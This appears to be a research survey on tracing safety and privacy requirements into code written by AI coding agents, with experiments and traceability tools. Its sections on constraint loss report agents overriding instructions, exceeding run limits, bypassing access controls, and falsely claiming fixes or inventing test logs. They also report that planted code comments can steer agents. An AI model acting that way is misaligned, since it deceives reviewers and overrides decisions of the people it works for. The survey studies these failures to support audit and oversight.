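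Someone also has to choose what to measure, and that is a moral choice. Suppose two groups of drivers differ only in how often they are drowsy, and in both groups the camera catches 90 per cent of drowsy drives and gives a false alarm on 5 per cent of alert ones. The camera is fair by the standard of equal error rates.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Drives | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Drowsy drives | 100 | 20 |
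| Correct alarms (90% of drowsy drives) | 90 | 18 |
| False alarms (5% of alert drives) | 45 | 49 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 67% | 27% |

An alarm is right two times in three for group A and about one time in four for group B, whose drivers will soon learn to ignore it. As long as the camera gives some false alarms and drowsiness is more common in one group, the camera cannot have both equal error rates and equally trustworthy alarms across the groups. The requirement "the camera shall be fair" does not specify which to choose. If the team writes down "equal error rates" and its reason for preferring them, the auditor can check whether the camera meets that requirement, and drivers can object to the choice.

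Honesty and respect for autonomy cannot be decomposed into requirements at all. A dashboard can mislead a driver with true figures, such as the range the car would have in mild weather when it is freezing outside. A manufacturer that wants more location data can make the car repeat its consent question every morning until the driver gives in, and each question will comply with VR-1. A rule against asking more than once a month would stop this, but a designer could still make the "No" button small and grey. Each new rule blocks one known way of putting pressure on people, but no finite list of such rules guarantees that the car respects its driver's autonomy.

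Rules that cover only part of a value are still worth having. For the rest, the matrix should name a person who reviewed the finished product for honesty or undue pressure, and give the date and the reasons for the verdict. This review is weaker than a test, but it is better than linking "honesty" to a unit test on the range calculation and marking the row complete.

### How often values reach requirements and code

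Software engineering research has paid little attention to most values. In *A Study on the Prevalence of Human Values in Software Engineering Publications*, Perera, Mougouei and Nurwidyantoro (2019) classified papers from 2015 to 2018 in some of the field's leading journals and conferences by the values they addressed, based on a widely used list from the social sciences. Only a small proportion dealt directly with values, 16 per cent according to *Investigating End-Users' Values in Agriculture Mobile Applications Development* (2022). For most of the values on the list, Perera and colleagues found very few relevant papers or none.

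Existing work is concentrated near the top of the chain. *Operationalizing Human Values in Software Engineering* (2021), a survey, identified 51 solutions for building values into software, of which 33 concern requirements engineering. These 33 include ways to find out what users value and record it in a form developers can use. The requirements solutions also have better support from industry trials than those for programming or testing. The survey uses this concentration on requirements and design to explain an earlier finding that the link between the design for a value and its implementation is often broken. Techniques from human-computer interaction research might help during implementation, but they often fail to reach software engineers.

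These counts of publications and methods do not measure what share of values reaches finished products. A company may protect privacy well without publishing anything, and a published method may have no users. Still, the counts suggest that a team trying to trace a value into code will find plenty of advice on the first steps and much less on the last ones, where AI coding agents do most of their work.

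### Could an AI company's own document head the chain?

Several AI companies publish documents describing how their models should behave. An auditor might hope to start a trace chain from such a document, since the model it describes also writes the code.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the values and behaviour the company intends for its Claude models. Anthropic uses it directly in training and treats it as the final authority on its vision for Claude, but warns that the models may not always live up to it. The document mostly gives reasons rather than rules, and reserves fixed "hard constraints" for a few high-stakes behaviours. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out a chain of command, under which the model obeys users and developers except in specified categories. The company's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the spec as a mixture of background values and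 explicit rules, which OpenAI revises as it learns from use.

Microsoft opened a consultation on its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct on 14 September 2026. *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) reports that the code ranks first, the policies of operators (the organisations that build on the models) second, and users' preferences third. Models must never resist shutdown or hide information from human auditors, and must fail at a task rather than meaningfully violate the code. *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Microsoft was not yet training models on the draft and planned a revised version towards the end of the year, to guide development from 2027.

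All three documents are about a model's conduct, whereas a carmaker's constraint is about the product. An agent could follow every clause and still write software that leaks location history, because nobody had told it about VN-1. In Microsoft's ranking, a carmaker that builds on a Microsoft model is an operator, so its consent rule enters as operator policy. The traceability chain for the car's code should start with that rule, and Microsoft's document limits what the rule may require.

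Some clauses could start a traceability chain for a different piece of software, the program that runs the agent and gives it access to files and tools. The checks below are illustrations and do not come from the companies.

| Clause | A possible check | How well it traces |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft: autonomous work has an agreed stopping condition, and needs new authorisation to go past it | The program ends the job at the condition and will not restart it without a person's approval | Well: code and a test |
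| Microsoft: models must not obscure the record of their actions | The program logs every action where the agent cannot edit it | Well for the actions, poorly for the agent's explanations of them |
| OpenAI: the assistant controls side effects | The agent can write only to files that the task names | Partly: a change to a permitted file can also do harm |
| Anthropic: Claude is honest, thoughtful and caring about the world | None that covers the clause | Poorly: review by people |

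OpenAI also publishes, with its specification, a sample of evaluation prompts meant to test its models' behaviour. These prompts resemble tests linked to a requirement, but a good result is evidence about the model and does not show that a particular function it wrote respects privacy.

A link to one of these documents has to cite a dated version, which OpenAI's archive of released versions makes possible. The right document to link to also depends on the model. Hennis notes that Microsoft's draft covers the company's own MAI models, one of which, MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, is built into the programming assistant GitHub Copilot, but not the other models it hosts. A developer who switches to another company's model halfway through a project may change the document at the top of the chain without noticing. Hennis advises organisations to treat Microsoft's draft as evidence of the vendor's position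 and not as a control, which seems right for the other two documents as well.

### The box-ticking objection

Decomposing privacy into requirements can weaken its protection. A designer can meet VR-1 with a screen worded to get a quick "yes", and the matrix will then show privacy as satisfied. That team may protect privacy less well than a team that has no matrix but still worries about privacy. Anthropic gives a related reason for preferring judgement to rules in most of its constitution. Rules make behaviour more predictable and easier to test, but people or models may follow them too rigidly or apply them badly in situations the drafters did not foresee.

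Somebody specifies the value anyway. If no person decides what consent means, the programmer or the agent decides it while writing the export function, and nobody else finds out. A values hierarchy makes the decision visible so that others can dispute it. The upward relation also gives a reviewer grounds to reject a requirement even when the software meets it. VR-1 exists for the sake of informed consent, so a consent screen that drivers do not understand has failed, even if it passes every test.

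This reply works only if somebody follows the links upward and has the authority to act on what they find. If the manufacturer asks 200 drivers what they agreed to and 120 don't know, the result has to go back to the people who wrote VR-1, just as a derived requirement goes back to the safety assessors. An agent can rewrite the screen in a minute, but the manufacturer then has to ask another group of drivers.

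## Where do agents lose constraints between goal and code?

Even after people have refined a constraint into a testable rule, such as VR-2 on location history, the agent writing the code may set it aside in favour of another value, stop following it late in a long session, miss it in a long list of rules, or break it while adding a later feature. Researchers have measured each of these failures, mostly in the step from a written instruction to the model's output. Their experiments do not start from a hazard analysis, so the figures do not show what share of safety goals agents lose.

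### One rule over twelve coding steps

Developers usually give a coding agent its standing rules in an instruction file, a text file often called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md that sits alongside the code and goes into the model's prompt. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) put one rule in such a file and asked the agent for 12 pieces of code in turn. The rule favoured one value over another, and the agent had two options, which a program could tell apart by searching the code. In the privacy tests, for example, the agent sent user records through a function with a setting called `anonymize`, and the rule required the setting to be either always on or always off.

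The experiment ran each condition ten times on three models (GPT-5 mini, Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1). In half the conditions, comments in the code argued against the rule. The mildest comments read like a colleague's tip, and the strongest warned that outside auditors had found a critical privacy problem.

The sharpest change came in a test of efficiency against security. The rule was to save time by trusting an earlier login check, but the comments urged the agent to check the user again before each sensitive payment operation. GPT-5 mini's violation rate reached 100 per cent by step 9. A second model, which judged whether each violation was deliberate, found a rise from 0 to 100 per cent over the same steps. Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 rarely broke this rule.

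GPT-5 mini's violations made the code more secure, as most violations did. The agents mostly abandoned constraints that opposed security or privacy, such as an instruction to write passwords into the source code, and mostly kept those that protected it. Grok Code Fast 1 was the exception. It was told to anonymise every record, but after reading comments about lost accuracy, it sent raw records and told the user it had done so to preserve data for machine learning. An agent that behaved the same way might export location history from the car because of a comment that the routing team needs it.

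An agent can also do harm by violating a constraint to protect a value such as privacy. Suppose the car must send its exact position to the emergency services after a crash, and an agent rounds the position to the nearest kilometre because a nearby comment mentions privacy. The project team had already weighed safety against privacy, and the agent has reversed their decision without telling them. Saebo and colleagues also point out that anyone who can add comments to the code could cause such a reversal on purpose, for instance by inventing a security concern.

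The codebases were small, and the rules were somewhat contrived to force a choice between two options. Some violations may have had nothing to do with values. GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 increasingly left out the required passwords even when the code had no comments opposing them, and the judging model found no sign of intent. Whatever the cause, an agent that follows a rule in its first few pieces of code may break it in the ninth, so an auditor has to check every piece.

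### Prohibitions in a long session

An agent can also stop following a constraint that nothing in its context contradicts. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) reports 4,416 trials on 12 models. Each trial was a scripted conversation about a fault in a web application. At turn 2, the model read a policy file with three requirements, such as including an incident number in every response, and five prohibitions, such as never using bullet points. At a preset turn between 5 and 25, the user asked for a detailed summary of the incident, and a program checked the summary against all eight rules.

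The percentages below are for Mistral Large 3, with 30 trials at each depth.

| Rule | Type | Turn 5 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Include the incident number | Demand | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Begin with a status label | Demand | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| End with an audit marker | Demand | 100 | 93 | 100 |
| No bullet points | Prohibition | 73 | 33 | 20 |
| No code blocks | Prohibition | 100 | 77 | 53 |
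| No headings | Prohibition | 100 | 93 | 87 |
| No first person | Prohibition | 100 | 100 | 97 |
| Never use the word "however" | Prohibition | 100 | 97 | 100 |

Safety rules are often prohibitions. SG-1 forbids acceleration without driver demand, VR-2 in effect forbids sending location history without consent, and the sentence that never reached Mars Polar Lander's software requirements was also a prohibition. A reader who saw the incident number in every response from Mistral Large 3 would have assumed that the model was still following the policy. A traceability matrix can mislead similarly, because it links to the code that implements required behavior but not to stray code that breaks a prohibition.

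All eight rules concern formatting, however, and Gamage has not tested whether prohibitions such as "never reveal a password" decay at the same rate. Only two of the five prohibitions decayed steeply, and both forbid things a model would probably do by default in a technical summary. Only four of the 12 models have results for individual rules. One of these, Gemma 4 31B, had just two violations in 363 trials. Qwen 3.5 fell from 60 to 10 per cent on bullet points, but it also left out the audit marker in more than half the trials at every depth, so demands are not always followed either.

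Gamage favors the explanation that the growing conversation draws the model's attention away from the policy file. Alternatively, models may imitate their own earlier responses. A response that includes an incident number gives the model an example to repeat, but one that omits bullet points does not. The experiment cannot fully distinguish between these explanations. Gamage recommends repeating the prohibitions before compliance falls below half, which means at least every ten turns for Mistral Large 3 and every seven for Qwen 3.5. This is easy to do, but a developer would have to measure the interval again for each model and each kind of rule.

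### Many constraints at once

Specifications contain far more than eight rules. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, asked 15 models for short essays that had to meet between one and 12 constraints, such as having exactly three paragraphs or avoiding a certain letter. A program made 369,753 checks. With k constraints, the average share that the models met was close to

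72.0% × 0.922^(k−1)

so each extra constraint cut the rate to 92.2 per cent of its previous value. The chance that an essay met all k constraints fell much faster, approximately as

e^(−0.376k) + 0.003

With five constraints, the first formula gives 72.0% × 0.922⁴ ≈ 52.0% and the second gives e^(−1.88) + 0.003 ≈ 15.6%.

| Constraints in the prompt | Average share met | Chance of meeting all |
|---|---|---|
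| 1 | 72.0% | 69.0% |
| 5 | 52.0% | 15.6% |
| 10 | 34.7% | 2.6% |

The two columns should agree for a single constraint. They differ only because each formula is an approximation. The measured value was 70.7 per cent.

Vasileva found that a model's failure on one constraint did little to predict its failure on another. This near-independence between constraints differs from the independence between steps in the loss arithmetic for the torque controller. Near-independence between constraints explains why full compliance becomes so rare as constraints are added. A single model that met each of five constraints 52 per cent of the time, independently, would meet all five in only 3.8 per cent of essays. The measured average is higher, probably because it mixes strong models with weak ones and easy constraints with hard ones. GPT-5.5, the best of the 15 models, first fell below a 50 per cent chance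 of full compliance at seven constraints, and 12 models did so at three or fewer.

These results also qualify Gamage's. A ban on one particular word held up better than almost any other constraint. Compliance was 98 per cent when the ban was the only constraint, and most of that remained with eight or more. The constraints that suffered most, such as a limit on word length, required the model to count or keep track of something throughout the essay. A model may therefore be fairly reliable at following a prohibition that it can satisfy with one simple choice, but more likely to break one that applies to everything it writes, such as the rule that no code except `export_data` may send data out of the car.

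Asking the model to plan first did not help. Letting it correct its own essay, or giving it five attempts and keeping any success, raised the limit by only one or two constraints. Five attempts produced about two-fifths of the gain expected from independent attempts, because the model tended to repeat the same failure. DO-178C requires independent verification at its higher levels, and these results suggest that a second run of the same model is a poor substitute for a second person.

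Some essays met a constraint in form only. When the task required code blocks, 82 per cent of the passing answers contained empty blocks. A coding agent could satisfy VR-1 in the same way, by showing a consent screen for a tenth of a second.

None of the essays involved software, and some of the constraints, such as writing palindromic sentences, are rare in specifications. The scores also depended on the settings, with Claude Opus 4.7 rising from tenth place to second when Vasileva let it write longer outputs. These are reasons not to apply the exact percentages to code, but the gap between meeting most constraints and meeting all of them also appears in coding tests.

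### Instruction files and changing requests

*MTAC-IFBench* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 100 software projects, each built up over five to ten turns. Projects had an average of about 91 constraints, some in an instruction file and others in the user's requests. Scripts and judging agents checked compliance at every turn, and their results matched human reviewers' judgments for about 92 per cent of the constraints sampled.

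GLM-5.2 did best, meeting 80.4 per cent of the constraints, but it met every constraint in only 12.7 per cent of turns. Compliance fell as the projects went on. GLM-5.2 dropped from 85.8 per cent in the first two turns to 76.1 per cent in turns 9 and 10, and Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped from 81.6 to 58.2 per cent. Only the longest projects reached those last turns, and those projects may have been harder, which could explain part of the fall.

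Rules in the instruction file lasted better than rules in the user's requests, which is a good reason to put VR-2 in the file rather than in a message on the first day. This result does not contradict Saebo and colleagues, who also used an instruction file but added comments with arguments against it. The file and the requests contained different rules, so the result does not prove that using the file made the difference.

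The models had the most trouble when a request replaced an earlier rule. If the team tightens the torque cut-off from 50 milliseconds to 30, an agent may keep writing code for 50. The old value can also come from the instruction file. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) describes this problem. A team that relies on the file therefore has to update it whenever a requirement changes.

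Many of the constraints governed how the agent worked, for example by requiring it to follow steps in a set order or keep a change log. Tests of the finished product don't show whether the agent followed these constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 delivered 90.2 per cent of the functions users had asked for but met all the constraints in only 8.7 per cent of turns.

The program that runs an agent can enforce some rules itself. *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (2026) compares two similar loops in which one agent writes code and another reviews it. One loop stated its limits only in the prompt, and an agent in it ran for 67 iterations against a limit of 30. In the other, the surrounding program enforced the limits and blocked edits to certain files, and no agent exceeded the limits. The prompt-only loop ran only three times, but its result is unsurprising.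 A carmaker could likewise build the car's software so that only `export_data` has network access, which would make it much less important for the agent to remember the rule. No such barrier exists for a rule like "the consent question must be understandable".

### Repeated edits to the same code

Certified software changes for years after its first release, and each change can break something that used to work. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents break earlier features as they extend their own code, using 36 programming problems split into 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint the agent received a new specification and its earlier code, but not the earlier conversation. Hidden tests then checked the new features and repeated all the tests from previous checkpoints. The agent had no requirements document or trace links to consult, so it had to rely on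 its earlier code to preserve earlier requirements.

GPT-5.5 ranked first of 15 models, passing every test at 14.8 per cent of checkpoints. If tests repeated from earlier checkpoints were excluded, the figure would be 28.1 per cent. Damage from later edits explains only part of the difference, because a requirement the agent never met also fails at every later checkpoint.

Newer models have barely improved on this. On the leaderboard for Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, GPT-6 Astra passes every test at 32 checkpoints (16.3 per cent), compared with 29 for GPT-5.5. Opus 5.5 reaches 14.3 per cent and Fable 5.1 13.3 per cent. These scores understate how often the main features work, because the hidden tests include many edge cases that the specification only implies. Opus 5.5, for example, passes the core tests at 74 per cent of checkpoints.

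The code also became harder to audit. Orlanski and colleagues measured structural erosion, the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. It rose in 77 per cent of the agents' runs, compared with 53 per cent of 473 human-written projects. In one case, a program's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. A trace link to a function that long is of little use, because the function may serve a dozen requirements and the link does not identify the relevant lines. Instructing the agents to write cleaner code improved their initial code but mostly did not slow the decline.

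Agents also change code that nobody asked them to touch. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports unintended changes inside functions in 59 per cent of coding tasks in the worst case, while changes to a function's name or inputs stayed below 5 per cent in almost every case. A traceability link that identifies `torque_permitted` only by name looks the same after an agent has rewritten the function's contents, so the link also has to record which version somebody reviewed.

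### Failures that developers reported

Laboratory tests cannot show what happens in ordinary use. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) searched 16,586 issues that users had filed on GitHub about coding models and tools. They confirmed 547 safety failures, none of which needed an attacker, and rated 326 of them high or critical. Violations of explicit constraints were among the three most common types, along with destructive operations (134 incidents) and agents bypassing access controls (100). In another 89 incidents, the agent lost track of the state of the project or of rules set earlier in the session.

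One developer told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add new code to a live system without modifying any existing code. The agent edited a configuration file anyway, and the system failed to start. When the developer objected, the agent falsely reported that it had undone the change. Al Hasan and Biswas found 86 incidents with an unsupported claim of this kind, and 53 in which the agent also produced false evidence, such as an invented test log. An auditor therefore cannot accept the agent's report that it has met a constraint.

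We cannot calculate a failure rate from the catalogue, because nobody knows how many sessions went well. The catalogue also leaves out most losses that cause no obvious failure, because a developer who never notices that an agent has dropped a privacy rule will not file a complaint about it.

### Which losses can a trace check reveal?

A trace check here means any check that uses the links between requirements, code and tests, including rerunning the linked tests. Several of the losses leave every link in place. None of these studies tried the checks, so the matches below between losses and checks are a judgement based on how each loss happens.

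| How the constraint is lost | Evidence | Trace check that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent follows another value instead | Saebo and colleagues | Run the test linked to the constraint on every new piece of code, not only the first |
| A prohibition fades during a long session | Gamage | Link the prohibition to a search of the whole program. A link to one function is not enough |
| The agent drops one constraint from a long list | Vasileva | Trace forward with a separate row for each constraint, and look for rows without code or a test |
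| The code meets the wording but not the purpose | Vasileva | None. A person has to compare the result with the goal |
| The agent keeps following a replaced rule | Wen and colleagues | Record the requirement's version in each link, and review every link to an old version |
| The agent breaks a rule about how to work | Wen and colleagues | None in the finished code. A log that the agent cannot edit may show it |
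| A later edit breaks an earlier requirement | Orlanski and colleagues | Run all linked tests again after every change |
| One function comes to serve too many requirements | Orlanski and colleagues | Count the requirements linked to each function, if the links are up to date |
| The agent rewrites a function without being asked | *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* | Record the reviewed version of the code in each link, and trace any change back to a request |
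| The agent falsely reports that it met a constraint | Al Hasan and Biswas | Run the linked tests outside the agent's control and compare the results |
| The agent deletes data or bypasses access controls while working | Al Hasan and Biswas | None. Restricted permissions and backups have to prevent or repair the damage |

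## Can agents write reliable trace links as they code?

Trace checks need links, and on a project where agents write most of the code, the agents will probably have to write the links too. An agent can record a link as it writes a line of code, while the requirement is still in its prompt. This should be easier than recovering the link from finished code months later. A script can then easily confirm that the link points to a real requirement, but confirming that the line meets the requirement is much harder.

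### Spec-driven development

In spec-driven development, the agent writes code from a written specification. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, contrast this with programming by chat, where the developer's intent is lost when the session ends. The specifications are usually Markdown files that agents draft and developers correct. Agarwal and colleagues found 470,795 of them in 73,030 public GitHub repositories. Developers first committed 92 per cent of the files in 2026.

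GitHub Spec Kit is one of the most widely used tools. GitHub describes four steps (spec, plan, tasks and implement), each of which produces a file for the next. For the torque controller, a developer would describe the feature in a few sentences, and the agent would write numbered requirements, then a technical plan, then a task list with an entry such as "write `torque_permitted`", and finally the code. The code does not have to mention any requirement.

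Spec Kit's commands are shortcuts to long prompts, as Microsoft's *Examine the GitHub Spec Kit* explains. Before any code exists, developers run one of them, `analyze`, to have the model check that the specification, plan and tasks agree. Gitpedia's *spec kit*, a copy of the project's introductory page, lists a newer command that compares the code with these documents and adds missing work to the task list. *From Prompt to Process* (2026) compares six such frameworks and describes Spec Kit's biggest weakness as its dependence on the agent interpreting the files well.

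OpenSpec, from Fission AI, keeps one lasting specification for each part of the system and writes a short one for each change. When the change is finished, OpenSpec merges the short specification into the lasting one and archives the short one. Its task lists name the code files that a change should touch, and a `verify` command compares the code with the change on request. *Citation Discipline in Spec-Driven Development* (Panda, 2026) describes another link in OpenSpec, a separate file created after the agent has written the code, which maps ranges of lines to parts of the specification. Inserting a line above a mapped range makes the map wrong unless the tool updates it.

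traceSDD puts the link in the code itself. The agent must end every non-trivial line with a comment that cites a numbered point in the specification, such as REQ-003.1.2.

Most of the 21 practitioners Agarwal and colleagues interviewed had seen specifications and code drift apart, either because the agent departed from the specification or because a later change left the specification out of date. If the specification gives 50 milliseconds for the torque cut-off and the code gives 30, a check can detect the mismatch but can't determine which value is wrong. Checks that agents run are also unreliable, and one tool maker's `verify` command worked about half the time.

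### A citation on every line

A short script can check traceSDD's citations.

1. Collect every identifier that the code cites.
2. Collect every identifier in the specification.
3. Subtract the second set from the first. Anything left is an orphan citation, an identifier cited in code that does not exist in the specification.

Suppose the code cites {SSR-1.1, SSR-1.2, SSR-9.4} and the specification contains {SSR-1.1, SSR-1.2, SSR-1.3}. Subtracting the specification's IDs from the code's leaves SSR-9.4, an orphan because the specification has no such requirement. The reverse subtraction leaves SSR-1.3, a requirement that no line cites. The script traces in both directions in a fraction of a second, without a language model.

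Panda tested the orphan check on Python programs written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 (20 tasks) and GLM-5-turbo (50 tasks). Each model completed each of its tasks three times, in separate sessions, under each of four conditions: traceSDD with citations, the same specification without citations, Spec Kit's format and OpenSpec's format. This produced 840 programs. Panda measured how similar the three versions of each program were, on a scale from 0 to 1. To see whether the script would detect unrequested additions, Panda planted extra functions, unauthorised imports and needless optimisations such as caching.

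| Condition | Similarity, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Similarity, GLM-5-turbo | Additions detected (Claude, GLM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| traceSDD, with citations | 0.535 | 0.510 | 86.4%, 88.0% |
| Same specification, no citations | 0.745 | 0.644 | 0%, 0% |
| Spec Kit | 0.460 | 0.434 | 0%, 0% |
| OpenSpec | 0.487 | 0.480 | 0%, 0% |

The script raised no false alarms in 210 checks of unaltered code. All the planted additions passed the programs' tests, so testing alone would have missed them.

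Citations made the code less uniform across versions. Panda attributes this to the many arbitrary choices about where to put citations, but the comparison removed all comments first, so the placement of citations cannot have lowered the similarity scores directly. The agents may have arranged the code differently to make it easier to cite. The difference was largest on easy tasks and not statistically significant on hard or large ones. It matters little to an auditor, who needs to understand only the version that ships.

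### False citations

The detection rates are less impressive than they look. The planted additions were supposed to cite fake identifiers, such as REQ-099.1.1, that appeared in no specification. Subtracting the specification's identifiers from those in the code is certain to expose a fake one, so 86 to 88 per cent is roughly the share of planted additions that had one. The script missed the rest because the model had left the citation off. The zeros also follow from the design, since the script has nothing to compare when code has no identifiers. They don't measure how many additions a reviewer or OpenSpec's `verify` command would have found.

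The absence of false alarms also means that neither model invented an identifier in 210 ordinary implementations. Orphan citations may therefore be rare when nobody plants them. An agent that adds an unrequested cache has a list of real requirements, so it is more likely to cite the nearest one, or nothing, than to invent an identifier. Panda suggests a second script to flag uncited lines, which would close the gap the experiment exposed. But with both scripts running, an unrequested line can pass only if it cites a real requirement, so the second script may encourage false citations.

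A false citation can also sit on code that someone did request. Suppose the specification splits SSR-1 into two points. SSR-1.1 requires the software to withhold torque unless the pedal or the cruise control demands it, and SSR-1.2 requires it to withhold torque whenever the brake is on. An agent writes:

```python
def torque_permitted(pedal, cruise, brake):   # [SSR-1.1]
    demand = pedal or cruise                  # [SSR-1.1]
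    return demand and not (brake and pedal)   # [SSR-1.2]
```

The last line violates the requirement it cites. It blocks torque when the driver presses both pedals, but if cruise control is on and the driver brakes for stopped traffic, the motor keeps producing torque. Both identifiers exist, every line has a citation and both requirements have code, so both scripts pass. The four tests from the running example also pass, because T-4 covers braking only while the accelerator is pressed.

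The citation still helps a reviewer, who can search for SSR-1.2 and only has to compare one line with one sentence. But a reviewer who sees the word "brake" on that line and the right identifier beside it may move on without comparing the two.

### Requirements that the compiler can check

A citation in a comment is only text, so a mistyped or outdated identifier causes no error unless someone runs a script to check identifiers. *ReqToCode* (Schlathölter, 2026) proposes making each requirement part of the program, which the compiler then checks.

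1. A tool reads the requirements from the company's database and generates a named code element for each, including its title, version and status.
2. Developers or agents refer to that element in the function that implements the requirement and in the tests that verify it.
3. The compiler rejects any reference to an element that does not exist.
4. When the company withdraws a requirement, the tool first marks its element as deprecated, and every use of it produces a warning. After a grace period the tool deletes the element, and the program no longer compiles until somebody deals with the remaining uses.

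Suppose the safety assessors reject DR-1, the requirement that the car creep forward with both pedals released. If the creep function refers to DR-1, the build will eventually fail, so the team can't overlook the function. If the links were kept in a separate matrix, the requirement might disappear while the function stayed in the car. But the quickest way to repair the build is to change the reference from DR-1 to SSR-1.1, and an agent told to fix the error may do that. Schlathölter lists redirecting a reference as one legitimate response, so a person should review every redirected reference.

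The compiler does not detect when a requirement's content changes but its name stays the same. In Schlathölter's example, a requirement to validate a sensor's range changes to include its unit, and the old code still compiles. The tool compares dates instead, and flags the code because it last changed on 29 January 2026 and the requirement changed on 18 February. Comparing dates would work less well with agents. If an agent reformatted the function on 20 February, the code would be newer than the requirement, and the tool would instead flag a change to the code with no change to the requirement. Recording which version of the requirement a reviewer last compared with the code would avoid this.

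Schlathölter acknowledges that a reference shows only that the code mentions a requirement, not that it implements it. The compiler rejects invalid references, but a function with no reference compiles normally. Schlathölter lists this as a limitation, but the paper's discussion of AI goes too far and says that code without a valid reference fails to build. The method has one working implementation, Ariadne, which generates elements for Java, C and C++ and traces its own requirements. Schlathölter reports no experiment comparing the method with others.

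### A graph maintained by a second agent

Neither method detects a requirement that the agent has partly ignored. *TraceDev* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a tourism system. The instructions for editing a cultural heritage record began with the condition that the agency has logged in. ChatDev, a system in which several language model agents build software together, produced code that followed the main steps but left out the login condition. Like the sentence missing from Mars Polar Lander's software requirements, the missing condition restricted when something may happen, and the main function appeared complete without it.

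TraceDev tries to prevent such omissions with five agents. One rewrites the requirements in a standard form, and others design the system, write the code and test it. The fifth, the validator, maintains a graph of trace links.

1. It splits the requirements into separate nodes, including one for each starting condition, step and quality requirement.
2. It adds nodes for the classes, methods and messages in the design, and for each code file.
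3. A language model decides which parts of the design correspond to each requirement.
4. A program parses the code to find where it implements each part of the design.
5. The validator looks for nodes with missing links and sends a report to the designer or developer, who revises the work. This can happen up to three times.

The login condition would have its own node, so a design that ignored it should leave a visible gap.

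Chen and colleagues compared TraceDev with ChatDev and a similar system, MetaGPT. The comparison covered 125 use cases (structured descriptions of how someone uses a system) from the tourism system, eTour, and an education system, SMOS. The table gives the share of tests that the generated code passed.

| Model and system | TraceDev | ChatDev | MetaGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, eTour | 53.63% | 23.40% | 18.71% |
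| Gemini 2.5 Flash, SMOS | 56.82% | 24.74% | 12.89% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, eTour | 47.19% | 16.52% | 20.01% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, SMOS | 44.78% | 16.80% | 16.01% |

TraceDev more than doubled the pass rate in every row, but the graph accounts for only part of the gain. Chen and colleagues removed one agent at a time, using DeepSeek-V3.2 on eTour. Without the validator, the share of required behaviour that a judging model could find in the code fell from 54.78 to 39.91 per cent, the largest fall on that measure. Without the tester, the share of tests passed fell from 47.19 to 13.9 per cent, the lowest result on that measure. The validator seems to help mainly with omissions, whereas running the code matters most for correctness. Removing the validator also removed its rounds of revision, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the links.

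The graph can also be wrong. Chen and colleagues aim for an approximate graph and worry mainly that incorrect links will cause unnecessary changes. An auditor should worry more about a link that hides an omission. If the design contains a method called `checkLogin`, the language model will probably match it to the login condition, and the parser will find it in the code. The path then looks complete even if the method always returns "yes". The graph does not include tests, so a reader can't follow it from the login condition to a test that tries to edit a record without logging in.

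### Do agents describe their own changes accurately?

A trace link is a short description of what a piece of code does. Agents also write longer descriptions when they submit a pull request, a proposed change for maintainers to review. Researchers have compared thousands of these descriptions with the code.

*Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) examined 23,247 pull requests by five agents and found a serious mismatch between description and code in 406 of them, or 1.7 per cent. The rate ranged from 0.4 per cent for Devin to 8.7 per cent for GitHub Copilot. Among 432 pull requests that people had judged partly or wholly mismatched, the most common problem was a description of changes that the agent had not made (45.4 per cent). Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check first that the change is not empty, so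 some of these were probably abandoned drafts.

The detector is a formula that compares the description's length with the amount of code, the file types it mentions with the files changed, and its wording with the type of task. On a hand-labelled sample, 74.2 per cent of the pull requests it flagged were true mismatches, and it found 54.8 per cent of all mismatches. If those rates held for the full set, about 301 of the 406 flagged pull requests would be true mismatches, and the actual total would be about 550, or 2.4 per cent of the set. The formula could not detect the mismatch between a description such as "the brake now overrides cruise control" and the faulty function shown earlier.

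Other comparisons are also fairly favourable to agents. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' descriptions were at least as similar in meaning to their code changes as people's were, with average scores of 0.94 and 0.93 on one measure. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) compared 33,596 pull requests by agents with 6,618 by people. Agents did better at describing individual commits, the small steps that make up a pull request (0.72 against 0.68), and slightly worse at summarising the whole (0.86 against 0.88). This gives some support to having agents write links for small pieces of code as they finish them. But similarity is a poor measure of whether a description is true. For example, "torque stops when the driver brakes" and "torque stops when the driver brakes with the pedal down" are similar sentences, but only the first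 describes a safe car.

### Separating the writer from the judge

Several practitioners in the study by Agarwal and colleagues insisted that an agent must not review its own implementation, which resembles the independence requirement in DO-178C. If an agent does review its own work, a single misunderstanding can end up in the specification, the code and the tests.

Scripts are the simplest independent check. *DO-178C Traceability*, a web page promoting an add-on for Spec Kit, describes a process in which a language model drafts requirements, designs and tests, scripts calculate the traceability matrices, and people approve the result. The scripts give the same answer every time, and anyone can read them. The add-on's developers have written 711 tests for them. The table lists what such scripts can confirm about a link.

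| Question | Can a script confirm it? |
|---|---|
| Does the cited requirement exist? | Yes |
| Does every requirement have code and a test that cite it? | Yes |
| Does every line have a citation? | Yes, once people decide which lines count as trivial |
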